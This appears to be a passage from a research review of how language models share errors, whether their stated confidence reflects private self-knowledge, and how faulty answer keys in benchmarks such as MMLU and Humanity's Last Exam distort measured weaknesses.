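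Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how likely each question's wrong options were to attract models. They then scored the pair's agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The average score was about 0.14.

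A score of 0.14 is a larger effect than it may seem. Suppose two models are each wrong 30% of the time, and when both are wrong, their answers would match by chance half the time. If their errors were independent, they would give the same wrong answer on about 9% of the questions that at least one of them missed. With a score of 0.14, they would do so on about 22%.

However, the score does not show that the models' wrong answers match more often. It would also be 22% if the models failed together on more questions and their wrong answers still matched only half the time. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure combines shared hard questions with shared wrong answers.

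Manrique and colleagues report a much higher figure. On average, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. They give no chance baseline, and the figure may not be comparable with the others. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed would count as 100%.

When nearly all models choose the same answer and it is marked wrong, the reference answer may be at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions in MMLU-Pro on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option that was marked wrong. Six of these questions had a wrong reference answer or more than one correct option.

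### What predicts shared errors

Kim and colleagues estimated how much more often two models give the same wrong answer when they share certain traits. The table shows the increases in percentage points.

| | Hugging Face (349 models) | Helm (71 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

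More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure. One possible reason is that accurate models rule out the implausible options, which leaves only the tempting ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether models from the same company make more similar errors. In the study of numerical estimates, models from the same family were not measurably more alike than others. Among models used as judges, the average correlation between two Gemini models was 0.40, about the same as between leading models from different companies. Both studies had too few models to reliably detect an effect as small as the one on Helm. The effect may be larger on Hugging Face because developers often build one open-weight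 model from another.

Manrique and colleagues also found that models clustered by ability rather than by company. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the researchers counted agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. Opus and Gemini were right on 87% and 91% of the questions, so they would have agreed on at least 77% even if they never missed the same question. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out the right answers.

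Tieman and Markou found that similarity in writing also gives some indication of whether two models share errors. They measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts together, since texts with many patterns in common compress well. After they adjusted for how often each character occurs, the shared-error score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. The relationship held on all ten benchmarks after they also allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance predicts.

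### Are the same subjects weakest?

There is much less evidence that models share weak subjects. In the Colombian test, the 15 models averaged 81% on labor law but only 71% on administrative and procedural law. Manrique and colleagues note that mostly the same models led in every area. That ranking does not show that the models were all weakest in the same areas, because the best model could lead in every area and still have different weak areas from the others.

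The difference between areas is uncertain. There were 23 questions on labor law and 53 on administrative law. If average accuracy varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points. Testing more models would hardly reduce this error, because they would all answer the same questions.

Giordano and Razniewski asked three models for facts about ten kinds of entity, which allows a more direct comparison. The rank correlation between the F1 scores of GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout across these ten domains is 0.83. It is 0.48 between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, and 0.42 between DeepSeek and Llama. With only ten domains, a correlation must be above about 0.65 to be clearly different from zero, and only the correlation between GPT-5.4 and Llama is that high.

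If models lacked the same bodies of knowledge, they should tend to get questions that need the same knowledge right or wrong together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such groups of questions in the answers of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which came from one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly with the options in every rotated order, only a borderline effect remained, which Ali traces to Llama 3.2 1B and two pairs of near-duplicates. A sample of 24 models could easily miss small groups of questions, but the result gives little support to the idea that models share large gaps in knowledge.

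The cross-test gives another reason to doubt the subject maps that Song and colleagues drew from their searches. One map shows GPT-4o failing mainly in culture and the arts, and GPT-4o-mini mainly in history, general reference and the social sciences. The two question sets were equally hard for the five other models, so this difference may come from the searches rather than the models.

Two models can look weak in the same subjects because both fail the same few unusually hard questions. Researchers could rule this out by adapting the Atlas's split-half test, giving one model half of each subject's questions and a second model the other half, so that the two have no questions in common.

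## Do models know their own limits or only what is hard for all?

Models tend to miss many of the same questions, so a model's uncertainty can predict its errors without reflecting anything particular to that model. A model might be unsure of its answer to a question about an obscure treaty because it lacks the fact, or because such questions are hard for language models in general. If its uncertainty reflects only general difficulty, another model's uncertainty should predict the first model's errors just as well.

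In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether models know their own limits, using 20 models and six benchmarks. They conclude that models have some sense of what language models as a class can do, but little sense of what they themselves can do. Their results support this conclusion for simple yes-or-no confidence. Studies of models' internal states have found a small amount of private knowledge, at least about factual questions.

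### Asking models what they can answer

In the main test, the prompt shows a question and asks whether the model can answer it correctly without some extra material. The model writes a brief explanation and then says yes or no. Moran and Whiting separately had each model answer the question and graded the result. They used between 421 and 1,000 items from each of these benchmarks:

- SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia passages, without the passages
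- MMLU-Pro, without the answer options
- LegalBench, which asks whether a contract excerpt contains a certain type of clause
- MathBench (their name for a set of competition problems) and OmniMath, which has olympiad problems, both without the worked solutions
- SciCode, which has scientific programming tasks, without the background facts

The researchers were looking for *individuated metacognition*, their term for a model's ability to judge, without attempting the items, which ones it can answer. The judgment has to be specific to that model and go beyond any signal all models share.

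### Tetrachoric correlation and factor analysis

Two models can rank questions the same way by difficulty and still give different answers, because one answers yes more readily. For example, model A might answer yes to 80 of 100 questions and model B to 40, all among A's 80.

| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 40 | 40 |
| A says no | 0 | 20 |

The models disagree on 40 questions, always with A answering yes and B answering no, and the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41. Yet both models could be ranking the questions in exactly the same order, with A answering yes to the easiest 80 and B to the easiest 40.

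Tetrachoric correlation recovers this hidden agreement. It assumes that each model has a hidden score for every question, that the scores follow a bell curve, and that the model says yes when the score is above its own cutoff. On a standard bell curve, 80% of scores lie above −0.84 and 40% lie above 0.25, so these are the cutoffs for A and B. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the hidden scores $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ for which

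$$P(Z_A>-0.84,\;Z_B>0.25)=0.40$$

where 0.40 is the share of questions to which both models said yes. In this example the correlation is 1. If the hidden scores were unrelated, both models would say yes to only 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the questions.

Moran and Whiting calculated this correlation for every pair of models. They then used factor analysis, which finds the smallest number of underlying scores, or factors, that can account for a table of correlations. For two models with correlation $\rho$, the shared factor accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variation and a leftover factor accounts for $(1-\rho)/2$. A correlation of 0.8 gives 90% and 10%, and a correlation of zero gives 50% each. With 20 uncorrelated models, each factor would account for 5%.

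| Benchmark | Largest factor | Next largest |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 55% | 29% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 17% |
| SciCode | 37% | 18% |
| LegalBench | 36% | 31% |
| OmniMath | 36% | 21% |
| MathBench | 25% | 12% |

On the factual benchmarks, Moran and Whiting conclude that models share one scale of difficulty and differ mainly in how readily they say yes. A model that said yes more often than others on one benchmark usually did so on the rest. Google's Gemini models were the most overconfident.

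A single scale is too simple, though. If 20 models shared only one factor, no other factor could account for more than about 5% of the total, which is one model's share. On every benchmark, the second-largest factor accounts for far more than that. Moran and Whiting attribute part of the excess to models that answer yes to nearly everything or nearly nothing, whose correlations are hard to estimate. That does not explain the result on LegalBench, where the two largest factors were both larger than those from randomly shuffled answers.

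The estimates for the mathematics and programming benchmarks are even less reliable. Some of the correlations there are inconsistent with each other, so no set of hidden scores could produce them all. Moran and Whiting treat those factor results as exploratory.

### Does the shared confidence track success?

Success also has one dominant factor on the factual benchmarks, accounting for about 68% of the variation on SQuAD. Moran and Whiting gave each question a score on the main confidence factor and another on the main success factor, then correlated the two. They repeated this for disputed questions only, meaning those that between 10% and 90% of the models answered correctly and that between 10% and 90% said they could answer.

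| Benchmark | All questions | Disputed questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.591 | 0.230 |
| OmniMath | 0.431 | 0.075 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.376 | 0.189 |
| SciCode | 0.277 | 0.149 |
| MathBench | 0.209 | 0.000 |
| LegalBench | 0.038 | −0.028 |

On SQuAD, confidence accounts for about 35% of the variation in success over all questions (0.591²) but only 5% over disputed ones. Most of the agreement between confidence and success therefore comes from questions that nearly all models can answer or nearly all fail.

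Some of this drop would occur even if confidence worked equally well on both kinds of question. Removing extreme cases narrows the range of scores, which lowers the correlation. If the filter halved the spread of the confidence scores, that alone would reduce a correlation of 0.591 to about 0.34, and filtering on success as well would reduce it further. It is also unclear why the disputed set is reported as 1,015 SQuAD questions when the stated total is 1,000.

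The wording of the confidence question also affects the result. In another version, Moran and Whiting told models that they had answered correctly with the extra material and asked whether they could have done so without it. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between the two factors fell from 0.376 to −0.312.

### Pairwise calibration

A more direct test compares two models on the same question to see whether the one with higher stated confidence is more likely to be right. Moran and Whiting call this *pairwise calibration* and measure it with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between the difference in the two models' confidence and the difference in their results. Tau runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the more confident model is no more likely to do better.

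The same comparison written as a covariance shows what it isolates. Let $c_A$ be 1 if model A says yes and 0 if it says no, let $p_A$ be 1 if it answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and define $c_B$ and $p_B$ in the same way. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{cov}(c_A-c_B,\;p_A-p_B)={}&\mathrm{cov}(c_A,p_A)+\mathrm{cov}(c_B,p_B)\\&-\mathrm{cov}(c_A,p_B)-\mathrm{cov}(c_B,p_A)\end{aligned}$$

The upper line measures how well each model's confidence predicts its own success, and the lower line measures how well it predicts the other model's. If each model's confidence predicts the other's success just as well as its own, the terms cancel and the result is zero.

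Average pairwise calibration was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on OmniMath and 0.072 on MathBench. Moran and Whiting then shuffled the questions so that each model's confidence stayed paired with its own result but not with the other model's, which removes the lower line of the formula. On every benchmark except MathBench, the average was clearly higher after shuffling, so most of the information in a model's confidence also applied to other models.

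Even the small positive values need not reflect private knowledge. In the next table, A is simply the stronger model.

| Questions | A's confidence | A's answer | B's confidence | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Right | Yes | Right |
| Medium | Yes | Right | No | Wrong |
| Hard | No | Wrong | No | Wrong |

Whenever the models' confidence differs, the more confident one is right, so pairwise calibration is perfect. But to achieve this, each model needs only the common ranking of difficulty and a cutoff that suits its overall ability. Two such models with equal accuracy would say yes to the same questions, so their confidence would not indicate which of them would succeed on a question that only one can answer.

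Comparing models of similar accuracy therefore tests whether their confidence reflects their particular strengths. When Moran and Whiting did this, average pairwise calibration fell to about zero on every benchmark except MathBench. The test could miss a weak link between confidence and those strengths, because 20 models form only 190 pairs and few are closely matched, but it rules out a strong link in the answers they collected.

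### Other models' confidence as a predictor

If a model's confidence mostly reflects how hard a question is for all models, the average confidence of many models should predict its success at least as well as its own confidence does. Moran and Whiting tested this with one or two typical models on each benchmark. To measure a model's own confidence, they asked it about each question 20 times, with some randomness, and used the share of yes answers. For the pooled confidence, they asked every model once and used the share that said yes. The table gives the AUROC of both measures.

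| Benchmark | Model | Own confidence | Pooled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| MathBench | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| OmniMath | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |

The pool did better in six of the seven cases. In the seventh, GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, the two predictors were practically equal. On LegalBench the pool's lead is of little use, since neither predictor was much better than guessing.

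This result does not show that the models lack private knowledge, because averaging also removes noise. Suppose a model's chance of success depends on general difficulty, with a variance of 1, and on its own particular strengths, with a variance of 0.25, and its confidence fully reflects both but adds random noise with a variance of 1. Its confidence would then have a correlation of 0.75 with its chance of success. If the other 19 models' confidence had the same makeup, the average confidence of all 20 would have a correlation of 0.88 with that model's chance of success. The average would predict better even though it reflects almost nothing about the model's particular strengths. A better test would be whether adding the model's own confidence to the average improves the prediction.

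### Solving the problem before rating it

MathBench was the only benchmark on which pairwise calibration remained among models of equal accuracy. Almost all of the effect came from pairs in which only one model was trained to reason at length, where the median was 0.129. Pairs in which both models or neither had this training showed no significant effect.

Moran and Whiting found the cause in the models' explanations. Reasoning models often solved the problem while explaining whether they could solve it, then based their yes or no on how the attempt went. The researchers counted an explanation as a case of this if it had at least three of five signs: phrases such as "which gives", mathematical notation, words for calculation steps, numbered steps, and more than 120 words. They had no labeled examples to test this rule on, but they report that the difference between the two kinds of model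 was not subtle.

Their definition excludes confidence that comes from attempting the task. Such confidence can still be informative, so someone choosing between models may not care about the distinction. However, getting it takes about as much computation as answering, and it helps less with factual recall, where there is often nothing to work out.

### Limits of the yes-or-no test

A yes-or-no answer hides degrees of confidence, since a model that is 60% sure and one that is 99% sure may both say yes. In the main analysis, each model answered only once, with randomness turned off, so the analysis would miss any private signal in how confident the model was.

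Some evidence suggests that models' explanations contain information that their final answers leave out. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the question and the explanation, such as length and the number of hedging words. The classifier had a higher AUROC than the model's own confidence on LegalBench (0.79 against 0.47), MMLU-Pro (0.71 against 0.63) and MathBench (0.70 against 0.63). The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because it was trained on graded answers that the models did not have.

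The changes to the benchmarks may also have made the models look more alike. Without its passage, a SQuAD question such as "How many people attended?" would have no definite answer, so every model would fail it, and most could predict that they would. Such questions strengthen the shared confidence factor and its correlation with success, but they do not test whether a model can identify its own knowledge gaps. The LegalBench items came from only 38 types of clause, so those results are weak evidence about confidence in law as a whole.

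The tests ran from February to April 2026, on models ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer versions have since replaced these models, and a model trained to judge its own answers could produce a different result.

### Evidence for private self-knowledge

The best-known evidence on the other side concerns models' behavior rather than the correctness of their answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts. They also trained each model on records of another model's behavior.

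| Model whose behavior was predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result is not simply due to one being a better predictor. But the advantage did not extend to longer responses or to other tests of self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that inherent differences between two models, such as their training data, can produce such a gap without any introspection. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies, though this ability did not readily transfer between tasks.

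Predicting an answer is also different from recognizing whether it is right. A model that always gives 1843 as the date of a treaty signed in 1851 could correctly predict its answer without detecting the error. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds that a model could predict its behavior by simulating its own response, which would not require it to monitor its internal states.

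Most direct comparisons have found that a model predicts its own correctness no better than another model can predict it. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict which MMLU questions it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen2.5 72B to predict the same thing about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This is weak evidence, because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting a correct answer every time would have done just as well.

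In the same study, a single predictor trained on the records of eight models had an AUROC of 0.890 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.857 for one trained on that model's record alone. The shared predictor had more records to learn from, but records from other models would have helped little if each model's errors were mostly unique to it.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for private knowledge in the internal states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using the internal state of either the target or another model as it read the question. On the full test sets, the target's own state usually gave little or no advantage. But the target and the other model were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a classifier that only predicted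 the other model's success could still be right about the target up to 80% of the time.

Ashuach and colleagues then tested the classifiers only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. The target's own state now had an advantage of about 5% on three factual datasets, for all three models, but none in mathematics. The size of this advantage is hard to interpret because any sign of the other model's success misleads the classifier on these questions. Still, the result suggests that models hold a little private information about whether they can recall a fact. Moran and Whiting's models may also have had such information but not used it in their yes-or-no answers.

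### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Training can make a model's confidence far more informative, even in subjects the training did not cover. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They defined accuracy as the probability the model gave to the correct option. The questions came from a medical benchmark, a set of arithmetic problems and MMLU-Pro, and they held back whole topics for testing. With MMLU-Pro, for example, the models trained on 11 subjects, including law and physics, and were tested on computer science, history and philosophy.

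Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Training may not account for all of this improvement, because Yax and colleagues then read the prediction from the model's internal state instead of having the model state a percentage.

On unfamiliar topics, the trained confidence mostly followed how concentrated the model's probabilities were, whether or not they were on the right answer. Yax and colleagues measure this *output consistency* using answer entropy:

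$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\log_2 K}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy in bits and $K$ is the number of options. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 1 − 0.24/2 = 0.88. If the 97% goes to a wrong option, the model's accuracy on that question is only 0.01.

For Qwen3.5-9B on held-out medical topics, trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was often confident about questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the held-out problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence went back to following consistency.

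Yax and colleagues describe tracking consistency as a first-person form of metacognition because consistency is a property of the model itself. But they did not test whether one model's trained confidence predicts another model's accuracy. If models tend to be inconsistent on the same questions, much of the correlation of 0.73 could still come from shared difficulty. Their result is therefore compatible with Moran and Whiting's. It also reveals a problem for anyone mapping weak subjects, because a model's confidence will be high in a subject where it has firmly learned the wrong facts.

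### Predicting errors from the question alone

If difficulty were obvious from a question's wording, a program could predict a model's errors without any information about the model's internal state. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, tested such programs, which they call assessors. They combined four ways of turning a question into numbers with three standard classifiers and trained each combination separately for 41 models, producing 492 model-assessor pairs.

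PredictaBoard scores each pair of model and assessor by how many questions a user could safely give to the model. The assessor ranks the questions by predicted success, and the user rejects the lowest-ranked ones. An *accuracy-rejection curve* shows how the model's accuracy changes as the user rejects more questions. The *predictably valid region* is the largest share of questions the user can keep without exceeding a chosen error rate.

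Suppose an assessor ranks ten questions, and the model gets the fifth and three of the last four wrong. If the user accepts up to 20% errors, the region is 60%, because one of the first six answers is wrong (17%). If the user accepts only 10%, the region shrinks to 40%.

Most assessors did little better than guessing on MMLU-Pro, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The predictably valid region shrank sharply when the permitted error rate fell from 20% to 10%. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, which the assessors had not trained on. The assessors were simple baselines, so better ones may be possible.

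Moran and Whiting suggest that models judge difficulty from surface cues such as length and vocabulary, but their own figures make this doubtful as a full explanation. On SQuAD, a classifier that used only such features of the question predicted success with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54, while the models' pooled confidence reached 0.75. The useful part of the models' shared judgment must come from something else. Their confidence may reflect how widely known a fact is, since rare facts are harder for all of them.

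### Using one model's doubt to map another's weak areas

When models are uncertain about the same subjects, one model's uncertainty gives a reasonable first guess about where another will fail. Combining the uncertainty of several models should give a better guess. A researcher could use that guess to choose which subjects to test first, before paying for any answers from the target model.

Raw rates of doubt are not comparable between models, however, because some answer yes more readily. Suppose model A answers no to 30% of law questions and 10% of history questions. On the bell-curve assumption, model B could have exactly the same difficulty estimates but a lower cutoff for answering yes, and so answer no to only 6% and 1%. B's law figure is lower than A's history figure, but that does not mean B is better at law than A is at history. The order of the subjects is the same for both models,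 with law harder than history.

Another model's confidence is least useful for finding what is unusual about the target model. If a developer left most medical texts out of B's training data, A's confidence would not reveal the resulting gap. B's own yes-or-no answers might not reveal it either if they also reflect what is hard for models in general. Finding the gap would require grading B's answers to medical questions and comparing them with other models' answers to the same questions.

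Moran and Whiting's correlations all compare individual questions rather than subjects. Shared doubt could predict a subject's average difficulty better than it predicts the difficulty of single questions, because averaging partly cancels out chance differences between questions. Researchers could use MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects to test directly whether one model's rate of doubt in each subject predicts a second model's errors there, and whether it does so as well as the second model's own doubt.

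## When a weak subject is a fault in the test

If most models do badly in the same subject, they may all lack the same knowledge, or the benchmark's questions on that subject may be faulty. If the answer key is wrong, correct answers count as errors. An ambiguous question has several defensible answers, but the key accepts only one. The questions may also cluster on one narrow topic, so the score is a poor guide to the rest of the subject.

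### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 law questions, and the answer key is wrong for 100 of them. A model answers 95% of the questions correctly, and its mistakes never happen to match a wrong key. It gets credit for 95% of the 900 questions with correct keys, or 855, so its measured accuracy is 85.5%. If the history questions have no wrong keys and the model is equally good at history, law will look weaker by 9.5 points. If the benchmark also subtracts a point for each answer marked wrong, the gap doubles to 19 points, because the model's net score in law falls from 90 to 71.

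Wrong keys distort Type-2 AUROC even more. Suppose the model has 99% confidence in each of its 950 right answers and 50% in each of its 50 wrong ones, so its true AUROC is 1. But the key marks 145 answers wrong, including 95 correct answers to questions with wrong keys. The 50 real errors all have lower confidence than the answers marked right, so they count 1 each. The other 95 tie with the answers marked right, so they count 0.5 each. The measured AUROC is (50 × 1 + 95 × 0.5)/145 ≈ 0.67, about the average for Natural Science in the Atlas.

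More generally, let $a$ be the model's true accuracy, $e$ the share of wrong keys and $A$ the true AUROC. If the wrong keys are unrelated to the model's confidence, then

$$\text{measured AUROC}=0.5+\frac{1-a}{1-a+ae}\,(A-0.5)$$

The fraction is the share of answers marked wrong that are actually wrong. The table applies the formula to three models with perfect confidence when 10% of the keys are wrong.

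| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Marked errors that are real | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.0% | 71% | 0.86 |
| 95% | 85.5% | 34% | 0.67 |
| 99% | 89.1% | 9% | 0.55 |

Wrong answer keys make a better model's confidence look worse. The model makes fewer real errors, so correct answers marked wrong make up a larger share of its recorded errors. Wrong keys on only 4% of the science questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the Atlas could account for all seven of its errors there.

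If an ambiguous question has two equally good answers, a well-calibrated model gives each about 50% confidence and is marked wrong half the time. Its accuracy and confidence both fall, but they still match, so AUROC need not fall. The subject then looks like one where the model lacks knowledge and its low confidence is justified.

### Cleaning benchmarks that models had nearly solved

Researchers tend to retire a benchmark once models score 90% to 95%, assuming that the remaining errors are mostly faults in the test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption on 3,662 questions from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the answer key where only the key was wrong, and removed questions that were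 contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete.

One word problem describes 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but its answer key was 2. Another begins with ten stalls but later mentions "each of the twenty stalls". In all, Vendrow and colleagues removed 662 questions, 352 of them from a single set of questions about images. They corrected 26 keys in the other 14 benchmarks. The table shows six of those corrections.

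| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Key corrected | Model errors due to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |

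The paper's text puts the faults in GSM8K at 5%, but the counts in the table come to 27 of 300, or 9%.

SQuAD2.0 shows how a faulty test can make models look weak in a subject. On the original questions, the models averaged 56.2 errors out of 250 (22%), compared with 16.6 out of 200 (8%) on Winograd, so reading comprehension looked like a much weaker skill. After cleaning, the error rates were 6% on SQuAD2.0 and 8% on Winograd. Many of the faulty SQuAD2.0 questions were meant to be unanswerable but were merely nonsensical, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

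The error rates after cleaning may be slightly too low. Vendrow and colleagues removed faulty questions that had counted against the models, but they did not inspect questions where every model's answer matched the key, so faulty questions among these stayed in the set.

Some failures were real mistakes by the models, and on high school mathematics only 5% of the errors came from the test. Three models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, tended to name the first of two events when asked which happened second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up an answer that was already a whole number. It correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats to get 737 buses, then answered 738. Vendrow and colleagues generated new questions of the same form to check whether these mistakes recurred. The three models failed over 85% of the questions about the order of events, and Claude made the rounding error on 20% of problems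 whose answer was a prime number.

Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also fail simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across groups of four related prompts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Because that figure is a share of errors rather than an error rate, it would be weaker evidence of a problem with vision if most of the prompts included images.

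### Uneven faults in MMLU

MMLU matters more for maps of weak subjects because the Atlas and several other studies rely on it. For MMLU-Redux (2024), 14 experts rechecked a sample of its questions and found faults in 57% of the virology questions they checked, compared with an estimated 6.5% of MMLU as a whole. They checked 100 questions per subject, which gives the virology figure a margin of about ±10 points, so chance cannot explain the difference. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in fewer than 1% of high school mathematics questions. A model that knew both subjects perfectly could therefore score far lower in virology.

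Experts also make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared their own labels with MMLU-Redux on 100 mathematics questions and disagreed on one, concluding that an expert had replaced a correct answer key with a wrong one. The share of questions labeled faulty also depends on the sample. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) matched 373 questions from its own MMLU sample to MMLU-Redux, and the experts had labeled only nine (2.4%) as faulty.

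An easier way to find faulty questions is to look for answers that many models share but the key rejects, the method that exposed faults in MMLU-Pro. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Of 69 disputed keys, 63 were wrong, and the answer the models shared was correct in 61 cases.

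Agreement between models is less reliable evidence of a wrong key elsewhere. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports hand checks of three disputed questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The checks found independent support for a wrong key in only one of them. Agreement is a reason to check the key but doesn't prove it wrong, because models share gaps in knowledge and can misread a question in the same way.

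*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer keys of 612 questions without seeing the answers of the 12 models tested. The set combined 552 questions on which the leading models disagreed or all 12 failed with 60 that all 12 had answered correctly, so that Claude could not assume every key was suspect. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then examined each objection, and 125 objections stood. This does not mean that 20% of all the keys were faulty, because the audited questions were not a representative sample.

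Among the 445 questions that divided the leading models, 60 objections stood. Of these 60 questions, 54 were ambiguous or had another equally defensible answer, four had wrong keys, and two had outdated keys. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. The reviewers may share the tested models' mistakes, so the objections are provisional until clinicians have checked them.

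### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI assembled Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects, from experts' submissions. They kept questions that leading models failed. Like AA-Omniscience's filter, this one also keeps questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 questions with correct keys and all 50 with wrong ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

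Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) explains that the exam's makers paid the public to report errors, removed questions whose errors reviewers confirmed, and finalized the set in April. The research organization FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry answers against published research, and announced in July that about 29% were incorrect or misleading. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* attributes the problem partly to the original review, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

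*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower estimate for its own questions. It reports that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, only slightly more than the 15.4% in the public set as a whole. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, so much of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from how much disagreement is required.

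In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later audited every subject. They had experts check each question, answer and written solution, and had models solve the questions independently as a further check. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One medical question was about the site of the damage in a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The answer key listed the reticular formation, but the correct answer is the midbrain, so a model that answered correctly would have been marked wrong.

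Many of the revisions changed only the written solution, which does not affect scores. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on the text-only questions where the problem or answer changed, and by about 8 to 12 points on all text-only questions. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the ratio of these gains implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that could affect the score.

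| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |

The ranking of models on the full test stayed the same, and it barely changed for the medical questions. Faults that all models share can leave the ranking unchanged, but they distort comparisons between subjects if they affect some subjects more than others. On the changed questions, accuracy rose most in physics and in biology and medicine, and less in chemistry and computer science, so a low physics score on the original HLE was partly due to faults in the test.

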